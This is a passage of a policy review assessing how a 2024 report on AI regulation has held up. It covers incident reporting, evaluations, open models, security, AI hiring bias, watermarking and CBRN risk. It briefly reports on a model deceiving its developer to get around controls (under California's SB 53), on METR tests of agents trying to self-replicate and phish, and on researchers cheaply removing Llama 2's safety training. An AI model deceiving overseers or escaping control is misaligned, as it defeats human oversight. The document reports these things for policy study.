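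These cybersecurity rules have no special category for AI. Cheng and McKernon were right that they can still cover an AI failure, because the definition in DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) includes harm from software defects. Cheng and McKernon were less accurate in calling the draft a plan for an incident database, since the final measures mainly standardise how companies report under existing laws. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* (2025) lists the reporting channels as a hotline, a website, email and WeChat.

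#### The United States

The report found no existing or proposed federal legislation on AI incident databases. It found only two narrow tasks in the 2023 Executive Order, one on theft of AI-related intellectual property and one on clinical errors. It overlooked a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order that, since 2021, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

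The duties for frontier models come from state laws. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
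|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity measures | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | In force since November 2025 |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Other network operators | 4 hours | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally applies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
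| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

#### The forecast and the gaps

In March 2024 Convergence Analysis predicted that the US, the EU and China would all require reporting of severe AI incidents within two to three years, so by March 2027 at the latest. China now requires it through its cybersecurity rules, and the EU requires it for the most capable models. The EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, Article 73, probably has little practical effect yet. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not postpone Article 73, but the rules on which systems count as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

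The US federal government has no general duty of this kind, so the forecast is likely to fail there if read strictly. But Convergence Analysis allowed for rules not designed for AI and enforced by several agencies. The order on car crashes arguably qualified three years before the forecast. Because the forecast is so loose, it deserves less credit than one that named the type of system and the authority.

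The chapter also identified three gaps, which remain only partly filled. The first was the lack of confidential reporting without punishment. Chinese operators that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may now receive a lighter penalty or none, and California protects whistleblowers. These measures make reporting safer, but they don't create a neutral body like NASA's to collect reports and publish the lessons.

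The law still doesn't require companies to report most near misses. Article 73 applies only once harm has occurred. California goes a little further by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Cheng and McKernon wrote that there were no "legitimate" proposals for international coordination, although the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had launched its AI Incidents Monitor in November 2023. The OECD added a common framework for reporting in February 2025. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reports under Article 73 of the AI Act (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The guidance is meant to align with the OECD's monitor, according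 to Taylor Wessing (2025).

In the nuclear industry's system, one of the chapter's precedents, countries share reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The monitor instead draws on published news, and its entries can be quite general. OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), for example, is an AI-written summary of a security company's annual report on hacking. Researchers can look for trends in such entries but will rarely find the technical cause of a failure.

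### Safety evaluations

Cheng and McKernon thought legislators were "bottlenecked" by a lack of good tests. Advanced models can do so many things that testing methods from other industries do not transfer well, and tests designed for AI were new. They argued that a government cannot require a company to pass a test until a reliable one exists. They doubted that regulators had the staff or expertise to develop tests themselves. AI companies did most of the research but had a conflict of interest, while outsiders had little financial reason to do it. In March 2024, Convergence Analysis could name only METR, a research nonprofit, as a reputable independent tester. The May report added Apollo Research.

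The report's example of a test is a 2023 METR study of whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The researchers built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. In each, a "scaffolding" program gave the model the goal and available actions, then carried out the model's plans, for instance by running code or controlling a browser.

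The researchers gave four agents 12 tasks. All four managed the simplest, finding a password in a file system, but none could obtain a university student's login details by phishing. One agent based its emails on a different person with the student's name and copied the code of Harvard's login page, which produced an unconvincing fake. METR concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate and adapt on their own, but warned that better scaffolding, fine-tuning or larger models could change this. The study is useful now as an early example of the method, but its results are not a sound basis for judging current models.

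One step in the argument is weak, because a law can require testing without naming the test. Article 55 of the AI Act does this by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing. Two months after the European Parliament passed that text, Cheng and McKernon wrote that AI-specific evaluations "aren't part of any major current legislation." They also said that powerful general-purpose models must undergo the same conformity assessment as high-risk systems, which the final Act does not require.

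The EU left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models for CBRN risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception suggests that qualified evaluators were in fact scarce. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but Article 55 binds companies whether they sign or not.

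A lack of technical methods did delay EU law elsewhere. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems. This was one reason legislators postponed the rules. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The bottleneck therefore affected when companies had to comply more than whether legislators could pass a law.

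China went further than either the report or the EU in specifying tests. Cheng and McKernon could not find out what its security assessments involved, but a Chinese standards committee, TC260, had published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* in February 2024. The document calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, so the document is better evidence that a government can set a pass mark than that anyone could set one for catastrophic risk. In July 2026 China's standards authority commissioned a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national research centre on industrial security.

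The doubts about government expertise also look too strong. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published results from joint tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But they depended on Anthropic for early access.

Cheng and McKernon's best forecast in this chapter was that legislators would not be content with companies testing themselves. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The legislature passed the requirement before researchers had agreed on a test.

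Some outside assessors already work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

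OpenAI (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The two testers that Cheng and McKernon named in 2024 are therefore among those with the closest access in 2026. Unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right of access, these assessors work under terms agreed with the companies they assess.

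## What does it find on open models, security, discrimination, labelling and CBRN?

### Open models

Registration, reporting and testing work best when a regulator can find the company responsible for a model. That gets harder once anyone can download the model and change it. Cheng and McKernon found no special rules for open models in China, and in the US only a consultation, which the 2023 Executive Order set up. The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its duties:

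- AI systems under a free and open-source licence fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk. In the final text the bans and the transparency duties apply to them too, which the report leaves out.
- Developers of open general-purpose models need not write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.
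- Suppliers of open-source components, other than general-purpose models, need no written agreement with the makers of high-risk systems that use them.

The Act's exemptions for open models do not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk or models that developers charge for. Cheng and McKernon confusingly write that the exemptions do not apply to foundation models, then list exemptions that do. They also write that the Act mentions only the benefits of openness, but they cite a recital that asks developers of open models in particular to notify the AI Office. The final version of that recital explains that compliance may be harder to secure after release.

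"2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape" leaves open whether an open-weight model such as Llama 2 would count as open source in the EU, because Meta had kept its source code private. The licence turned out to matter more than the source code. To count as open source under Article 53 of the AI Act, a model must have its weights and information on its architecture and use published, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama 2 would probably fail. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, is stricter than the EU, as its 2024 definition for AI also requires the code and detailed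 information about the training data.

The case against releasing weights is that safeguards are easy to remove and a release can't be undone. Palisade Research removed the safety training from Llama 2, spending about $200 on the largest version. In another experiment that Cheng and McKernon quote, participants asked an ordinary and an altered version of Llama 2 for help obtaining a pandemic agent. The researchers concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such agents, however good the safeguards. But no comparison group used only a search engine, so the experiment can't show how much the model added.

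More than 1,800 people signed a Mozilla statement defending open models, which argued that people misuse closed models too, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that tight control would itself be dangerous. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) also points to the record of open-source software, which runs the servers of over 60% of websites, and cites a 2021 EU report that found its economic benefits far greater than its costs. The comparison is limited because most people who find a flaw in a web server want to fix it, whereas someone who strips the safeguards from a model is removing them on purpose.

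Much of the dispute is therefore about how much an open model adds to what malicious users can already get. There are also intermediate positions, such as the "tiered or controlled access" in the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*. Cheng and McKernon mention a technique for making models resist harmful fine-tuning, but researchers had tried it only on small, narrow models and had to know the misuse in advance.

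The American consultation ended with a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on 30 July 2024. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it as cautiously optimistic that the benefits of open models would outweigh the risks. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, the federal approach was to collect evidence about the risks of future models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers whether or not they release their models' weights. Convergence's prediction that the disagreement over open models would persist has been largely accurate so far.

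### Security of frontier models

The security concern with closed models is theft. China had detailed privacy laws, including a requirement to store citizens' data in the country, and had extended them to training data, but it had no specific rules on protecting model weights or code. The EU required high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with training data), and required "adequate" security for models with systemic risk. Cheng and McKernon thought the US gave security the most attention, because it wanted to keep its technology from China.

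Convergence Analysis judged that legal duties on security would hardly change what the leading labs do. A lab's model weights are its main commercial asset, so it already has a reason to guard them, and it can afford a large security team. Officials lack the expertise to check a frontier lab's defences and have mostly fined companies after a breach.

The claim that labs and regulators have "well aligned" incentives is the weak point. A lab loses money if a competitor steals its model, but if a criminal group or hostile government uses the model to hurt people, most of the harm falls on others. Those are the harms that Cheng and McKernon say regulators worry about. Strict security also slows researchers down, which is a disadvantage when labs are racing each other. In the week the report came out, RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes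 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. RAND considered the highest level, meant to protect against the most capable states, out of reach at the time.

Anthropic's conduct in 2025 gives some support to both views. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it introduced more than 100 security controls that no law required, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. But the company's own standard did not aim to stop a state that targeted it specifically, which is the attacker the US government cares about most.

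Other companies' records are less reassuring. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that the company had not told the public or the police. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. As far as is publicly known, neither case involved model weights, so they are evidence only about the labs' general security.

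The report's list of things a lab must protect covers user data, weights, code and training data, but not a model's answers. A competitor may not need the weights if it can train on those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

Cheng and McKernon were right that security rules would target a small group of companies. SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights, and it counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is over $500 million. Such a rule may not add any controls, but it publicly commits a company to the ones it describes, which is a modest effect but more than the report expected.

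The chapter is also inconsistent about privacy law. It calls laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) effective "in practice", but on the next page calls their enforcement "sporadic and inconsistent". The second description fits the rest of the argument better.

### Discrimination

Chinese regulators dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags from the final Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. The later generative AI measures require steps against discrimination by race, sex, age and other traits, but do not specify the steps. The US had the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and had instructed agencies to write guidance.

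Cheng and McKernon overstate the scope of the EU AI Act when they write that its high-risk category covers every system that might discriminate. The Act lists particular high-risk uses and requires providers to examine their data for bias. The chapter gives biased adverts as an example of discrimination, but most online advertising is not on the list.

Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments postponing the rules for hiring also extend the GDPR's legal basis for some data processing to detect bias. This matters because a company needs some information about people's ethnicity to check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group.

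#### Is bias easier to prove in an algorithm?

Cheng and McKernon argue that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does, provided the accuser has access to the algorithm. Under the American courts' *McDonnell Douglas* test, a rejected applicant must show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, often by finding a comparable person whom the employer treated better. Cases about discrimination against a group may need fake applicants or large statistical studies. With software, a statistician can submit thousands of CVs, change one detail at a time and measure the effect on the score.

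The comparison is a little unfair to human cases, because *McDonnell Douglas* is for intentional discrimination. American law also recognises "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, and the accuser does not have to prove intent. Courts have applied this to employers' tests since the 1970s.

#### Mobley v. Workday

The report omits the case that best tests the argument. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional bias but let the disparate impact claim go ahead.

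In May 2024, Convergence Analysis expected class actions over high-risk AI systems to begin within five years, and an American court to create a standard for judging biased algorithms. If a proposed class action counts, the first prediction had already come true fifteen months earlier. The defendant in that case is a software vendor, not an employer using the software.

The second half is still open, and has until May 2029. Lin has decided who may sue and on what grounds, but not how to measure bias:

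- In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a "low bar".
- In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) points out.
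- In June Lin allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software picks up signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).
- In July Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

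Cheng and McKernon asked whether developers must remove phrases that hint at a person's sex or race, and the claim about employment gaps raises a similar question. The plaintiffs make a similar point about race, since Mobley's CV names Morehouse, a historically Black college. Lin has let the disability claim proceed without deciding whether it is true.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify their classes. On 10 November Workday opposed this and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Its filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, show gaps in the report's argument. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. It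 adds that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one side's arguments, and Lin will not hear them until 9 March 2027. Even so, they suggest that besides access to the algorithm, a plaintiff needs to know who belongs to the protected group, whom the software scored, and whether an employer acted on the score. Experts cited by Claims Journal say there are few such lawsuits partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI.

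Private lawsuits have also become more important. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley, but in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

### Labels and watermarks

A label tells people directly that AI made something. For instance, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 put five coloured squares in the corner of each picture, though anyone could crop them out. A watermark is a signal in the content itself that often only a computer can detect.

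One simple method changes the least important digit of a number. For example, changing the last digit of the binary number 1001001, which is 73, gives 72. If the number is a pixel's brightness, nobody will see the difference, but software can read a message from many such digits. Compressing the image can destroy the message. Other methods alter the frequencies that make up an image and survive more editing.

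A third approach, used in the technical standard C2PA, attaches a signed record of where a file came from. Cheng and McKernon conflate this with watermarking. They write that DALL-E 3 would add invisible watermarks that are much harder to remove, but the OpenAI page they link to is about C2PA data, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

"2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape" describes labels and watermarks as cheap and useful but easy for a determined person to defeat, especially in text. That is still a fair summary. Its claim that neither legislators nor AI labs were seriously considering hidden marks in text was less accurate. The EU's duty to mark AI output covers text, and in October 2024 Google DeepMind published a method that slightly shifts a model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect. Open-weight models add another difficulty, because users who run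 them can often switch the watermarking off.

| Rule | Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Labels that people can notice, and hidden ones in the file's data | In force since September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text | Applies to new systems since 2 August 2026, and to older ones since 2 December |
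| EU AI Act, rest of Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI; disclosing deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| US AI Disclosure Act | A fixed disclaimer on all AI output | Lapsed in January 2025 |

China already required labels on deepfakes when the report appeared. The 2025 measures are much more specific and also apply to online platforms. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or may be, synthetic. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels. A provider can leave off the visible label if a user asks, but must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

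The report also mistakes a Chinese rule on "labelling" training data for a disclosure duty. The rule covers annotation, which means tagging examples so that a model can learn from them, and doesn't require public disclosure.

In the EU, systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 had a four-month grace period to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The Act requires a machine-readable mark, which need not be a watermark. Cheng and McKernon also say that developers must disclose deepfakes, but the final text gives that duty to whoever uses the system to make them. They overstate the rule on training data too, since developers must publish a summary of what they used, which can be far less detailed than a list of every copyrighted work.

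### CBRN hazards

Cheng and McKernon make their strongest criticism in the last chapter, where they call existing and upcoming rules on AI and weapons of mass destruction "wholly insufficient". They found nothing specific in China's main AI regulations and only a recital in the EU AI Act. The 2023 Executive Order went further. Besides imposing reporting duties, it commissioned several studies and set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but most of this was preparation for rules that might come later.

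The criticism was largely fair, though it left out the connection between the EU AI Act's recital and its binding articles. Those articles require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recital lists CBRN among the risks that deserve attention.

The evidence for the danger itself is less consistent. The chapter says studies by RAND and OpenAI found that current language models were no more open to misuse than ordinary internet searches. A few pages later, it says AI is "demonstrably already capable" of making biological and chemical weapons easier to produce.

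Neither study supports the second statement. RAND had teams plan hypothetical attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how experts rated the plans' viability. OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students internet access, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. Those with the model did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The results are compatible with a small effect but don't demonstrate one.

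The report cites an experiment in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxic substances. Within six hours, it generated thousands of molecules that it predicted would be deadly. Cheng and McKernon wrongly attribute the experiment to a Swiss federal institute. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran it for a conference that the institute had organised. The report also says they used "the same model" as an earlier antibiotics study, but that was a separate project by other researchers.

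The experiment does not resolve the contradiction, because it showed that AI can help experts with design, not that it helps a novice to produce or use a weapon. Specialists ran it with their own software and made none of the molecules. One paper that the chapter cites distinguishes the risk that chatbots let more people attempt an attack from the risk that specialised design tools increase the harm skilled people can do. The chapter confuses the two by describing language models as a kind of design tool.

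The worry about chatbots has become more serious since then. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Active Site, a research group, later ran a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without models from mid-2025. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks, although they seemed to do somewhat better on some steps. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the trial offers only limited reassurance about them. Even so, the word "demonstrably" was not justified in May 2024.

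The US has dropped the Order's reporting duties, while the EU has included CBRN in its code of practice. Under SB 53, expert-level help with CBRN weapons is a catastrophic risk that large developers must address in their published frameworks. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 mentions the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is only guidance.

Progress on screening DNA orders has been slower. Cheng and McKernon wanted mandatory screening, which would work regardless of which AI model a customer had used, or whether they had used one at all. The US framework of April 2024 applied to suppliers only through conditions on federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise it.

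On nuclear weapons, the chapter reported talks between the US and China about limiting the use of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a statement of principle with no means of verification, and it allows both countries to use AI in the early-warning systems that would inform that decision.
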